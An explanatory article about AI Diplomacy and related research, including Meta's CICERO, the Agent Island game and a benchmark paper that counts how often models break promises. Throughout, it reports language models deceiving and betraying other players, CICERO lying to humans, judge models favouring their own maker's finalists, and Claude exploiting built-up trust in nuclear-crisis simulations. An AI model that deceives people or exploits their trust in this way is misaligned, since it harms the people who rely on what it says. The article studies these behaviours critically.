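# Alex Duffy's AI Diplomacy experiments and his case for games as AI benchmarks

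## Who Alex Duffy is and why he wants AI tested with games

AI Diplomacy is a project in which large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, play the board game Diplomacy against one another. Seven models each play one of the great powers of Europe in 1901. They exchange messages, form and break alliances, and fight for territory. Alex Duffy, who then led AI training at the media company Every, released the project in June 2025, with its code open to anyone and a week of games streamed live on Twitch. He intended it as a benchmark, a standard test for comparing AI models. He has since co-founded Good Start Labs, a company that tests and trains models with games.

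Duffy's background is mostly in teaching people to use AI. According to AI Engineer's conference profile *Alex Duffy*, he co-founded AI Camp, where students built working AI products, and served as its head of product. He then became vice president of AI at Salt AI, where he led researchers working on drug discovery, before joining Every, where he ran training and consulting for clients in journalism, finance, construction and technology. He started AI Diplomacy at Every in the spring of 2025. Tyler Marques, whom he had known for years, built most of its software, and that October they spun the project out of Every as Good Start Labs, with Duffy as chief executive. He has said that his consulting clients kept asking whether they could trust AI and what would be left for them to do. He thinks benchmarks answer both questions, because people learn how far to trust a tool by watching it attempt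 something they care about, and somebody has to decide what counts as a good result.

### How Diplomacy works

Diplomacy has no dice, so only the players' orders change the board. The map has 34 marked provinces called supply centres, and the first player to own 18 of them wins. Each power begins with three centres and three units (armies or fleets), except Russia, which begins with four centres and four units. Players can keep only as many units as they own centres, so early gains tend to grow.

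Each turn, players first negotiate, and their agreements aren't binding. In Duffy's version, a model may send up to five messages in this phase, to one rival or to everybody, according to the rules that appear alongside his launch essay on Every's *AI Diplomacy* page. Each player then secretly writes an order for every unit, and all the orders take effect together. A unit can hold (stay where it is), move into a neighbouring province, or support another unit. A fleet can also convoy an army across the sea. Every unit has a strength of one, plus one for each unit supporting it, and an attacker must be stronger than the defender to enter a province.

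Players need each other because of support. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates support with a German fleet in the Skagerrak, the sea beside Sweden, and an English fleet in Norway. Suppose a Russian fleet is holding Sweden without support. If Germany attacks alone, the sides are equal and Russia keeps Sweden. If England orders its fleet to support the attack, Germany has two against one and takes Sweden. England gains no territory from this, so it will normally want something in return. Germany can't see England's order until everyone's orders are revealed together, so if England promised support but ordered its fleet to hold, Germany finds out only when the attack fails.

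Players call the game with messages full-press Diplomacy, and the silent version no-press.

### Benchmarks as memes

Duffy's case for using such a game starts from the complaint that most AI benchmarks are static. They use a fixed set of questions or tasks, like a school exam. Language models have become so good at exams that many of these tests are saturated, meaning all the leading models score too high for the test to separate them. In his June 2025 essay, Duffy points to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which had recently taken down its popular leaderboard for this reason.

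Duffy argues that a test becomes important when people pass it on. "Benchmarks are memes," he writes, using the word as the biologist Richard Dawkins did in the 1970s, to mean an idea that spreads from person to person. His favourite example is the programmer Simon Willison, who for his own amusement asked each new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. Other people picked the test up, and Google mentioned it in the keynote of its 2025 developer conference. Counting the letter R in "strawberry" spread in a similar way.

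Once a test is famous, laboratories work on it. Duffy explains that if a model succeeds at a task only 10 percent of the time, for example, its makers can collect the successful attempts and train the next model on them, until that model succeeds 90 percent of the time. In *Benchmarks Are Memes*, a talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair in San Francisco, Duffy (2025) describes the life cycle of a test. One person has an idea for a test, the idea spreads, the laboratories train or test on it, and eventually it saturates. He placed the video game Pokémon about halfway through this cycle, since Claude and Gemini could then play it only with help, and SuperGLUE, a language-understanding test from the GPT-3 era, at the end. Saturation doesn't bother him much, because by then the models have become good at what the test's inventor cared about. He concludes that whoever invents the tests gets a say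 in what AI becomes.

As a warning, Duffy cites a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released in the spring of 2025, which agreed with its users however bad their ideas were. He blames a measure built on thumbs up and thumbs down, because people give a thumbs up to answers that flatter them. The conference's write-up of the talk corrects him slightly, citing OpenAI's account that user feedback was one reward signal among several interacting changes.

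The general claim that laboratories chase prominent scores is hard to dispute, but the pelican and strawberry examples support it less than they seem to. In each case, a test became well known and models later passed it. Models were improving at nearly everything in those years, so we can't tell from either example whether the test's fame made a difference. The flattery case is better evidence because the signal was used in training and the behaviour followed it.

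Duffy wants a benchmark to have five qualities. It should be multifaceted, so that many strategies can succeed and creativity helps. It should be accessible, so that small models can take part as well as large ones and ordinary people can follow along. It should be generative, producing successful attempts that can serve as training data. It should be evolutionary, getting harder as models improve, because people learn little from the difference between scores of 96 and 98 percent. And it should be experiential, resembling real-world situations. He also wanted a spectator sport that might interest people outside AI, such as his barber, and he wanted to see which models would keep their word under pressure.

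Diplomacy does well on most of this list. There are many ways to win, every game leaves a long record of messages and orders, and the opponents get harder as models get better. It does least well on the last quality, because much of ordinary working life is unlike a game where only one player can win, betrayal is an accepted part of play, and no court or contract enforces promises. Still, people in the real world do bargain with others whose interests partly conflict with their own.

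### When the game becomes the target

If laboratories train towards whatever test becomes popular, they can train towards a popular game too. Duffy would hardly deny this, since being useful for training is one of his five qualities. In an interview about his company, Every's *We Taught AI to Play Games*, he calls a game "both the evaluation and the training arena in one". But training on a game makes it a less reliable test of general skill. As long as nobody has trained for Diplomacy, a model that wins has probably shown some general skill at planning and bargaining. After a laboratory has run its model through a hundred thousand games, a win may show only that the model has been trained on Diplomacy.

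Models already know something about well-known games, even without deliberate training on them. *OmniGameArena* (2026), a benchmark of twelve video games built from scratch, reports that models could recognise the games in existing benchmarks from screenshots and recall how they worked. Diplomacy dates from the 1950s and players have been writing about its strategy ever since, so a language model's training data presumably includes a good deal about it.

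A contest does offer a score without a ceiling. *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026), a Stanford paper, tested this independently of Duffy, with a game modelled on the television show *Survivor*. Seven models play under anonymous names. In each of five rounds, every surviving player picks another for a private conversation, then all of them argue to the group for staying in, and they vote one player out. The five eliminated players choose the winner from the last two, so a model has to get rid of its rivals without turning them against it.

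Murphy ran 999 games with 49 models and gave each model a skill number, λ. A model's probability of winning a game is its λ divided by the sum of all seven players' λs, so beating strong opponents raises the estimate more than beating weak ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was far ahead at 5.64, followed by GPT-5.2 at 3.10 and GPT-5.3-codex at 2.86. At those ratings, GPT-5.5 would win about 64 percent of games played against GPT-5.2 alone. It won 68 of its 152 seven-player games, while an average player would win one in seven.

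In May 2026 the game still separated the best models clearly, which a saturated test cannot do. Murphy acknowledges several limits. If future models all level off at about the same skill, they will trade wins and the benchmark will saturate. The models also had no stake in the outcome. Jurors were 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for a finalist from their own maker than jurors from other companies were. The effect was largest for OpenAI's models, at 15.7 points, and too small to detect for Anthropic's. This favouritism complicates the scoring, because the formula assumes that a model's skill does not depend on which other models are playing. A more basic limit, which also applies to Duffy's game, is that the λs only rank the models in the pool relative to one another. They don't show whether even the best of them would persuade a person.

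People worry more about a second difficulty, which is that Diplomacy can reward deceit, so laboratories that train models to win it may be training them to deceive. Dan Shipper, who started Every, raised a version of this concern in the interview, and Duffy replied that the rules can change. A laboratory that wants an honest model can instruct it never to lie, and can add a classifier, a second program that reads the negotiations and checks that the orders match them. Training would then reinforce telling the truth. Another customer might want to allow deceit, and Duffy thinks the choice belongs to whoever is building the model.

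There is some evidence that changing the rules changes which strategies succeed. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues at DeepMind studied artificial Diplomacy players that could agree on contracts about their joint moves in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game* (2022). Players that broke their contracts could exploit the others, but they lost most of that advantage when the others tended to punish contract-breakers. This supports Duffy, but only on behaviour inside the game. Shipper then asked whether a model that had learned not to lie in Diplomacy would also stop lying elsewhere. Duffy had no experiment to cite. He answered with an intuition that large models come to hold one shared version of a concept across many settings, and he hoped that a model's private notes could be made reliable.

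### CICERO and the problem of an honest player

Meta had already tried to build an honest Diplomacy player, CICERO, which it introduced in 2022 with message filters roughly like those Duffy describes. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) presents CICERO as the first AI to play full-press Diplomacy at a human level. CICERO combines a planning system that decides what to do with a language model of 2.7 billion parameters, small by today's standards, which Meta trained further on messages from 40,408 human games played on the website webDiplomacy.

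The planner works by predicting everyone's moves. It assumes that each player i picks a policy πᵢ, a set of probabilities over possible orders, so as to maximise

uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ·D(πᵢ‖τᵢ)

The first term is how well the player can expect to do given what the others are doing. The second is a penalty for straying from τᵢ, the policy that a model trained to imitate people would predict in that position after that conversation. Here λ sets the size of the penalty and is unrelated to Murphy's λ. Meta needed the penalty because an AI that learns only by playing against copies of itself can become very good at the moves while following conventions no human ally would understand. CICERO uses the predictions to choose its own orders and its preferred orders for its correspondent. The language model then writes a message to fit those plans, and filters discard messages that are nonsensical, contradict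 the plan or reveal too much.

Meta entered CICERO in an online league between August and October 2022 without telling the other players it was a machine. Over 40 games it averaged a score of 25.8 percent, against 12.4 percent for its 82 opponents, and it ranked in the top 10 percent of players who had played more than once. Players had five minutes for each negotiation, which probably helped CICERO pass as a person.

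Bakhtin and colleagues say they achieved this while keeping CICERO "largely honest and helpful" to the people it talked to. They did so mainly by basing each message on the moves CICERO was planning when it wrote the message. Andrew Goff, a leading Diplomacy player who worked on the project, said in Vice's *Meta’s Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie* that CICERO, like the best human players, played better when it did not lie.

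Park, Goldstein and colleagues disagreed in *AI Deception* (2023) after reading the game transcripts. In one game CICERO, playing France, arranged for Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised England that it would defend England there, and once England believed the promise, it told Germany they could go ahead. Another time, after its servers had been down for ten minutes, CICERO told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. Mike Lewis, one of CICERO's designers, had said that it would never intentionally backstab an ally, though it might change its mind. Park and colleagues argued that a change of mind cannot explain the North Sea case, because CICERO planned the betrayal before it made England the promise.

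The essay *We need to talk about Cicero* explains how both sides' accounts of CICERO could be accurate. CICERO recalculated its plans every time it sent or received a message, so each message could technically have matched its plan at that moment, even if the plan then changed, several times in a row. The essay calls this an absurd standard of honesty, which seems right, since a promise meant only for a moment is useless to an ally.

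The transcripts show that CICERO deceived people, but not how often it did so compared with the people it played. Wongkamjan and colleagues measured how often each broke commitments in 24 new games, where paid human players filled 69 places and knew that a computer was playing. They used a program to compare promises in messages with the orders that followed. They found that CICERO broke a commitment to a human in 0.76 percent of its messages, while humans did so to each other in 1.5 percent of theirs. Yet people suspected CICERO of lying about twice as often as they suspected each other. So "largely honest" seems fair compared with human players, but "never backstabs" was wrong.

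CICERO's filters compared a message with the current plan. The classifier Duffy proposed in his reply would compare it with the final orders, a stricter test that would have caught the promise to England. But the program Wongkamjan and colleagues used makes that same comparison, and only about half of the broken promises it flagged were real. It also missed a human player's false agreement to an alliance, because such an agreement names no particular move. A current language model would surely read the messages better, but some of the best human players mislead without ever stating a falsehood, which would remain a problem even if the model read every message perfectly.

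### What winning at Diplomacy measures

CICERO's victories also raise the question of how well Diplomacy tests negotiation. It won 20 of the 24 games against people in the 2024 study, and Wongkamjan and colleagues tested whether communication helped it win. They had copies of CICERO play 180 games against each other, with three of the seven players able to send messages and the other four silent. Depending on the game, the three sent normal English, only messages about specific moves, or random messages from old games. Players using the best kind of communication gained 0.2 of a supply centre more than those sending random messages, a difference indistinguishable from zero, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres.

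The results against humans were similar. When people suggested a move to another person, they changed that person's orders 21.1 percent of the time, while CICERO changed people's orders 10.9 percent of the time. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, said in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that CICERO is good because it has seen a great deal of Diplomacy and "knows what moves to make". The experiment with copies probably understates what talk can do, because CICERO is also hard to persuade. Still, CICERO beat experienced players at a game famous for negotiation while being noticeably less persuasive than they were. Agent Island has no board and votes decide everything, so a player can't make up for weak persuasion with strong board play.

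Unlike CICERO, Duffy's players are general-purpose models with no special Diplomacy training or planning system, and they play each other instead of humans. This makes AI Diplomacy a more natural test of the models people actually use. But it no longer measures them against human players, so a model that fools the other six may mainly show that those six are easy to fool. Tactics can also still decide a game, though at a more basic level. Duffy mentions in the interview that some models were better than others at writing their orders correctly, and a model that can't do that will lose however well it negotiates. Win counts alone therefore don't show whether a model lost because it negotiated badly or because it misread the map. Finding out requires reading its messages, private notes and orders side by side.

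## The public AI Diplomacy games of June 2025

The idea for AI Diplomacy came from an exchange on X about testing language models with games. The participants included Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Noam Brown, who had helped build CICERO.

The first version that Duffy and Marques built barely worked. *How We Made AI Diplomacy Work* (Duffy, 2025) recounts that they converted the map into tables of every territory, unit and possible move, which grew longer each turn. Games froze partway through, and the models gave seemingly random orders, many of them illegal. Sam Paech, an AI researcher working with them, asked whether Duffy could play from that information himself. He couldn't, so the team rewrote the tables as short plain-text summaries of who controlled what, which territories bordered each other and which moves mattered at that moment.

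They also had the models track things that a human player would keep in mind. Each model rated every rival from -2 (enemy) to 2 (ally) and updated the ratings each turn. It also kept a private diary, where it set goals and reflected on past moves and negotiations. The diaries are important evidence about deceit because an entry written before the orders can show that a model planned to break a promise, rather than breaking it by mistake or after a change of mind.

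The project launched on 5 June with 18 models. Four were from OpenAI, three each were from Anthropic and Google, and the rest included models from DeepSeek, Meta, xAI, Mistral and Alibaba. The Twitch stream had a three-dimensional map, a synthetic narrator and a "space ballad" that Duffy had made with an AI music tool. He puts the live audience at 50,000.

### What the team told the models

A model's behaviour in these games depends partly on its prompts, the written instructions it receives before it acts. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) printed a set of prompts in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, their August research paper. In these, each model's goal is "world domination" through control of 18 supply centres, and it should expand aggressively and avoid passive holds. The instructions for writing orders rule out settling for fewer than 18 centres. The instructions for negotiations require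 strategic messages that advance the model's interests.

These standard prompts contain no instruction to lie, no ban on lying and no mention of draws. In ordinary Diplomacy the surviving players can agree to a draw, but Duffy said in his interview with Every that the team had explicitly told the models this was impossible. So the June prompts probably differed from the August ones on this point, and may have differed on others.

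One of the August prompts tells the model to summarise each round of negotiation for its own later use. The summary should cover its plans for that turn, including any moves it has agreed to and "whether you intend to fulfil them". A model that writes down a plan to break its word is therefore answering a direct question. The plan is still the model's own, since it could have answered that it would keep every agreement. But if the June prompts contained a similar question, the confessions in the diaries were less spontaneous than they look when quoted alone.

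The same caution applies to the project's most quoted line. DeepSeek's R1 opened one game with the message "Your fleet will burn in the Black Sea tonight." In his launch essay for Every, Duffy wrote that the model had decided on aggression "unprompted". Nobody had asked R1 for a threat, but if the June instructions resembled the August ones, the team had told it to expand aggressively, and a threat is a fairly natural way for a language model to follow that instruction.

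### How many games there were

Every has not been consistent about how many games it ran. Its newsletter *Would Your LLM Ever Lie to You?* says the team ran "dozens of games lasting up to 36 hours each", while in its Product Hunt launch post the company wrote "countless games". Firstpost's *What if chatbots do the diplomacy?* (2025), a news article summarising Duffy's essay, gives the number as 15. Most likely, the team ran dozens of games during development and Duffy took the essay's results from 15 of them. This fits with the project's public files, which include a game from 17 May, almost three weeks before the launch. The safer number for judging the published results is 15.

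With so few games, a model can easily miss out on winning by chance. Suppose all 18 models were equally good, each was equally likely to get a seat, and every game had a winner. Any particular model would then win a given game with probability 1/18, and the chance that it won none of the 15 would be

(17/18)¹⁵ ≈ 0.42

So a single model's failure to win is almost no evidence of its ability. If all 18 models were equally likely to win each game, the chance that none of the three Claude models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4) won would be (15/18)¹⁵, or about 6.5 percent. That is some evidence that the Claude models were weaker than average in this set-up, but it isn't strong, and any games that ended without a winner would weaken it further. Repeated wins are harder to attribute to luck, because an average model would have an expected total of less than one win across 15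 games.

### How each model played

OpenAI's o3 was the clear winner. Duffy told Every that it built coalitions, schemed against other players and noticed when a rival was becoming too strong. Firstpost reports a diary entry in which o3 wrote that it had deliberately misled Germany, played by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and was ready to "exploit German collapse". The entry is better evidence of deceit than a broken promise would be, because it records both the deception and its aim.

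Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro also won, by Duffy's account mainly because it understood the board and its options and carried out its plans well. This doesn't fit well with the subtitle of his essay, according to which the most successful models "learned to lie, deceive, and betray". "Learned" is also misleading. These were ordinary commercial and open models that nobody trained between games, so they already had whatever skill at deceit they showed.

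R1 came close to winning more than once. Duffy said it told stories well and cost about a hundred times less to run than o3. Every reported in its newsletter that R1's personality changed with the country it was playing, which suggests that its threats were part of a role rather than a fixed trait of the model.

Duffy named o3 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick among the biggest schemers. Maverick was good at finding allies and then planning betrayals, though he doesn't credit it with a win. Alibaba's QwQ-32B, playing England, wrote 300-word diplomatic messages and was eliminated early. The newsletter's explanation is overthinking, which may be right, but a player can also be eliminated early because its neighbours happened to attack it first.

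The Claude models won no games. When Dan Shipper remarked in the interview that Claude kept losing because it was "too honest", Duffy agreed but gave a different explanation. He said that Claude kept pushing for a draw even though the team had ruled draws out. Wanting everyone to share the result is a preference for peace, and whether a player has that preference is independent of whether it is honest. Claude may even have pushed for draws simply because it failed to take in the instructions.

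### The four-way draw

The best-known game of the series included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Firstpost outlines the game, and Every's newsletter describes what appears to be the same game from o3's side.

Opus began as an ally of Gemini, which was playing Germany. When Gemini looked likely to win, o3 organised the other powers into what the newsletter calls a "stop Germany coalition". It needed Opus to change sides, so it offered a four-way draw. Opus accepted and turned against Gemini. o3 was also secretly protecting Germany from elimination, presumably so that a weakened Germany would keep the other coalition members busy. Once Germany was no longer a threat to win, o3 betrayed Opus, eliminated it and won the game.

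If o3 had understood its instructions, its offer of a draw was false from the start, because no plan could have led to one. The offer therefore can't be defended the way CICERO's defenders could defend its messages, by saying that each one matched its plan at the time.

Opus had received the same instructions, so it should have known that the offer was worthless. Its defeat therefore looks more like credulity than honesty. Opus also abandoned its ally, Gemini, before it lost, although Every wrote in its Product Hunt launch post that Claude Opus 4 "refused to betray anyone". Opus may have told Gemini openly that it was leaving, or believed that a draw would be good for everybody. Most Diplomacy players would still call this a stab, because Gemini lost an ally when it needed one.

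### A Claude model that broke its promises

The game of 17 May casts more doubt on the picture of Claude as honest. *Diplomacy Game Analysis* (2025), a summary generated by the project's software, lists 228 notable moments in the game and labels 84 of them betrayals. Claude 3.7 Sonnet played Italy, Grok 3 played Russia, and o3 won as Germany.

Claude repeatedly assured Austria that it would respect their non-aggression pact, right up to its attack in the spring of 1902. It coordinated the attack with Russia and moved its army from Venice into Trieste, an Austrian supply centre. Austria had also broken a promise a year earlier, when it said it would keep its Trieste fleet on the defensive and then sent it to Albania.

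In the autumn of 1908 o3, playing Germany, wanted to attack Warsaw from Galicia and needed a strength of three to beat Russia's two. Claude promised that its army in Rumania would supply the missing support. The army held instead, the attack failed and Russia kept Warsaw. A year later Claude confirmed the same support several times, but its army held again while Claude was talking with Turkey about joint action against Germany.

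o3 did much the same on its way to victory. In spring 1912 it told both Italy and Russia that its army in Galicia would withdraw to Silesia, and sent it to take Budapest. In autumn 1914 it promised to support a Russian army moving out of Warsaw and attacked Warsaw itself.

The summary's totals deserve little weight. One of its highest-rated betrayals involves no recorded promise. The software inferred an alliance from the phrase "erstwhile Habsburg ally" and counted Italy's attack as breaking it. The holds in Rumania are also ambiguous. In the version of the harness (the software connecting the models to the game) that Duffy and colleagues describe, a unit holds by default if its model fails to produce a valid order, so an army that should have given support may hold because of an error. That default can't explain the capture of Trieste, because an army enters a neighbour's territory only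 when ordered to.

Every's newsletter said that the Claude models "couldn't abandon their collaborative instincts" even when they had to deceive to survive, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did deceive in the second year of this game. Although this was a different Claude model from the one in the four-way draw, the newsletter's claim covered the whole family. One game can't establish how often Claude 3.7 Sonnet deceives.

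Later accounts also cast doubt on the idea that Claude models are too gentle to play well. In the October interview, Duffy said that Claude 4 "does great either way", meaning with plain or more aggressive prompts. Every's *To Improve LLMs, Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena* likewise calls Claude Sonnet 4, one of the original 18 models, a strong, fast player without special prompting. Sonnet 4 may have had easier opponents and an easier set-up in the later games, but the change suggests that its character does not prevent it from competing.

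### What the press made of it

Journalists mostly repeated Every's account of the models' characters. Firstpost wrongly called the winner, o3, "ChatGPT 3.0", which readers could easily mistake for GPT-3, a much weaker model from 2020. It also likened R1 to China's "wolf warrior" diplomats, based only on DeepSeek's location in China.

Tech Newsday's *Artificial Intelligence Models Play Global Conflict and Diplomacy* (2025) concluded from Claude's defeats that honesty makes a player less competitive against adversaries. The games can't support this conclusion, because only a few models won any, and one of those, Gemini, apparently relied more on tactics than on deceit. CICERO, which also played Diplomacy, is a counterexample, since it broke commitments less often than its human opponents did and usually beat them.

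The most sceptical coverage came from the technology site Xataka On. In *A Programmer Had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Other AI Models Play a Strategy Game*, Lacort and Alfaro call the experiment a "technological Rorschach test", in which observers see human motives in the output of a statistical system. They argue that the apparent betrayal is only "parameter optimization" and the apparent loyalty a constraint from training. They also describe Diplomacy as a 36-hour board game, confusing the game's length with that of Every's longest run.

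Their warning about personality is sound, and their own article shows the need for it. A few lines earlier, they attribute o3's ruthlessness to the values of Silicon Valley and R1's drama to the influence of "specific cultures". But their point about betrayal goes too far. No parameters changed during these games, so "optimization" describes how the models were made, not what they did while playing. And whether o3 misled Germany doesn't depend on whether o3 has feelings or a character. The logs show that it told Germany one thing, wrote another in its diary and gave orders that matched the diary.

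### Whether a lie in a game counts

Diplomacy's rules allow lying, and people don't consider players dishonest for it, any more than they do poker players for bluffing. The team had also told the models to win. So o3's conduct is poor evidence that it would deceive someone who asked it for help with a contract.

The games show that o3 could maintain separate false stories with several players over a long game, and that it would do so when deceit served its goal and no instruction forbade it. The ability seems likely to carry over to other settings, but the willingness may not, because it could depend on the model recognising that it is in a game where everyone expects lies.

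In the interview with Every, Shipper asked Duffy how a company should judge whether a model is trustworthy from a game in which it is supposed to lie, given that it shouldn't lie in other settings. Duffy answered that a developer can change the rules to get the kind of model it wants.

That is a sensible answer about what to build, but Shipper was asking how to interpret what the models had already done. A model that lies in Diplomacy could be dishonest in general, or it could be an honest model that understands the game. The June games don't show which, because every player was allowed to lie. Duffy suggested instructing a model never to lie as part of a training method, and that instruction would also make a better test. If o3 had deceived Germany after being told not to lie, the rules of Diplomacy would not have excused it. Running the same position with and without the instruction would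 show how much o3's honesty depended on being told not to lie.

Evidence from another game suggests that Claude's behaviour depends a good deal on the setting. In early 2026 a researcher at King's College London published a study in which language models played the leaders of opposing states in simulated nuclear crises. According to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), the players were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. All three used tactical nuclear weapons in nearly every simulation, and Claude did best, winning 67 percent of its games against two newer models.

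Its success seems to have come partly from deceit. *Shall we play a game*, the researcher's own account from King's College London, says that all three models built up reputations in order to exploit them later, and calls Claude "the master" at this. So a model from the supposedly peaceful family won by getting its opponent to trust its signals and then exploiting that trust. Sonnet 4 had also been on Every's list in June 2025, so the release of a less scrupulous Anthropic model in the meantime can't explain this.

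These crises were also games, so they have the same weakness as evidence about how Claude treats its users. But they are evidence against the idea that Claude lost at Diplomacy because of a settled refusal to deceive. Claude's mastery appeared only in the scenarios without a deadline.

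## The research paper: measuring play, promises and persuasion

The June games can't show how well each model plays or how often it breaks its word, because there were only 15 of them and the line-ups changed. Duffy, Sam Paech and five co-authors tried to measure both in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, which they posted as a preprint in August 2025. AAAI, a long-running AI conference, published a revised version in March 2026 in a special track on AI alignment.

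### How the harness works

The harness lets even small models finish a full game without any training on Diplomacy. Before each decision, it describes the position in text. For every unit, it lists the neighbouring provinces, the nearest enemy units and the nearest supply centres that the player doesn't own. It works out routes separately for armies and fleets, because an army can't march across the sea. The model also receives a list of legal orders, the orders from earlier turns, and its own goals, diary and ratings of its rivals. Duffy and colleagues print an example for an Italian army in Venice, with an Austrian fleet next door in Trieste and nobody in Tyrolia. The example wrongly labels Tyrolia an unclaimed supply centre. If the same mistake occurred in real games, some models may have tried to capture supply centres that didn't exist.

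All seven models write their messages at the same time, usually over several rounds. Each then summarises what it has agreed to, updates its ratings and writes its orders. If a model takes longer than 30 seconds or gives an illegal order, the harness prompts it again before defaulting to a hold. The game engine rejected between 6 and 14 percent of orders, depending on the model.

Two details of this process affect the results on promises. The summary prompt includes a warning that the model won't see the full negotiation log when it writes its orders, so it has to carry its promises forward in its own notes. The list of legal orders includes support for the model's own units but not for anyone else's, so a model that has promised to support an ally must work out the correct order itself.

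The team tuned the harness with a method they call Critical State Analysis. They froze a game at one phase and replayed that phase 30 to 120 times with different prompts, which took about an eightieth of the computation of playing full games. Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral, gave more successful orders when the prompt repeated the possible moves in a short list and included 12 worked examples. It also did better when the team removed the record of earlier orders, because past actions tended to influence the models' choices.

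### The benchmark and its score

In the benchmark, the model under test always plays France, and six copies of Devstral-Small play the other powers. Each model plays 20 games, with three rounds of negotiation per turn, and the games stop after 1925. Keeping the country and the opponents the same removes much of the luck that made the June results hard to interpret. But it also limits the benchmark to one of seven starting positions, and a favourable one, since the copies of CICERO in the 2024 study did far better as France than as Russia.

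The score for a game is

score = Y_alive + SC + W × (Y_max − Y_win)

Y_alive is the last year the model was still in the game, up to the final year Y_max. SC is the number of supply centres it held at that point. W is 1 if the model won and 0 if it didn't, and Y_win is the year of the win. The published scores make sense only if the years count from 1900, so that 1925 is 25.

A model that is eliminated in 1910 has no centres left and scores 10. One that survives to 1925 with 12 centres scores 25 + 12 = 37. One that wins in 1915 with 18 centres scores 25 + 18 + (25 − 15) = 53, because a winner gets full credit for survival and a one-point bonus for each year left before 1925. Survival is worth a lot on this scale, since a France that only keeps its three original centres until 1925 scores 28.

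OpenAI's o3 came first with 41.2 ± 3.1, just ahead of Kimi-K2, an open model from China's Moonshot AI, with 40.6 ± 3.7. Mistral-Small, which is about the same size as the opponents, scored 31.1 ± 1.1. Even a win in the last possible year is worth at least 43 points, so o3 must have failed to win some of its games against six small models.

The margins of error for the top six models overlap, from o3 down to Llama 3.3 70B at 38.1 ± 2.5. Twenty games are enough to distinguish strong players from weak ones, but not to rank the strong ones. More games would help, though testing o3 already cost $250, compared with $15 for Mistral-Small.

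Duffy and colleagues checked the ranking against Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. The correlation was 0.65, which suggests the game measures something related to general ability without merely repeating the leaderboard. But the comparison includes only 12 models, so a 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.9. The paper's claim that performance clearly rises with model size has exceptions. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, scored higher than a Qwen3 model with 235 billion.

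The team also asked why o3 barely beat Kimi-K2. The other players rated o3 warmly even when it had a large army, and rated Kimi-K2 much lower. The team thought these good relations might be making o3 reluctant to attack its friends. They ran the benchmark again without messages, and o3's lead grew from 0.65 points to 3.1. Only the lead without messages was statistically significant (p = 0.021, compared with p = 0.79 with messages).

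This is weak support for the idea, because the change in the lead could easily be chance. The p-values imply standard errors of roughly 1.3 and 2.4 points for the two leads, which gives the 2.45-point change a standard error of about 2.7. Even if the change is real, Kimi-K2 might gain more from talking than o3 does, for instance because its threats make weaker models give way.

### How much the prompts matter

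Under the original instructions, the smaller models mostly ordered their units to hold, which rarely wins anything. Mistral-Small did so 58.9 percent of the time. The team rewrote the instructions in three steps, each more aggressive than the last. In the first, they told models to support their own attacks first and their allies' second, and Mistral-Small's hold rate fell to 45.8 percent. In the second, they described nearly every hold as a wasted turn, and the rate fell to 40.8 percent. In the third, they told models that their units were "conquistadors, not castle guards" and that holding meant a zero percent win rate, and the rate fell to 24.1 percent.

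Devstral-Small also won more games as France with the most aggressive prompts, winning nine out of ten, compared with three out of ten with the baseline prompts. Ten games is a small sample, but if the prompts made no difference, a gap that wide would appear only about 2 percent of the time.

Whether GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August, seemed better at Diplomacy than Claude depended on the prompts. In his interview with Every, Duffy said that GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting was very low on the leaderboard with the baseline prompt, but gained more from the optimised prompts than any other model. His August essay for Every described it as turning from "a patsy into a formidable contender". Claude Sonnet 4 had the best results without the optimised prompts, and o3 still led overall.

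Duffy sees this as useful information, because a model that responds strongly to coaching suits people who have time to write a careful prompt. That seems reasonable, but a single score is hard to interpret when it depends so much on the prompt. The paper describes the baseline prompts as minimal instructions that capture how models behave out of the box, although even these tell the model to expand aggressively. Duffy told Every that the team had optimised the aggressive prompts against weak opponents. Constant attack may work well against six copies of Devstral-Small but badly against players who attack undefended borders.

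### Counting broken promises

The team measured betrayal in four models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and Mistral-Small), using eight games for each. They used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, as the judge.

One copy of GPT-4o reads the messages the tested model sends as France and picks out the promises. It sorts them into defence (such as a non-aggression pact), neutrality (staying out of a conflict), offence (a joint attack) and support. If there are several possible promises, the team keeps the one GPT-4o is most confident about. A second copy compares that promise with France's next orders. It marks the promise as broken if France attacked the other player, helped somebody else attack them, or failed to do what it had promised. The betrayal rate is the share of promises marked as broken.

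Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest average rate, at 35.2 percent, and Kimi-K2 had the highest, at 51.2 percent. The rates varied much more between types of promise:

| Share of promises broken | Defence | Neutrality | Offence | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
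| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Duffy and colleagues interpret this pattern as "an emergent understanding of strategic cost". On this view, models keep promises that require little sacrifice and break those that would limit their options.

A simpler explanation is that some promises are harder to carry out. A model can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, and these models often did nothing. To keep a promise of support, it has to remember the promise without the negotiation log, work out an order that isn't on its list, and write it correctly. If it gets the order wrong, the unit holds, and the judge can count that as a failure to act. Across the leading models, only about half of the orders to support a move succeeded. Some of the rest failed because an enemy interfered, but others were legal orders that had no effect, which typically means the units' orders didn't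 match. A player who meant to keep every promise but made mistakes with orders would produce much the same table.

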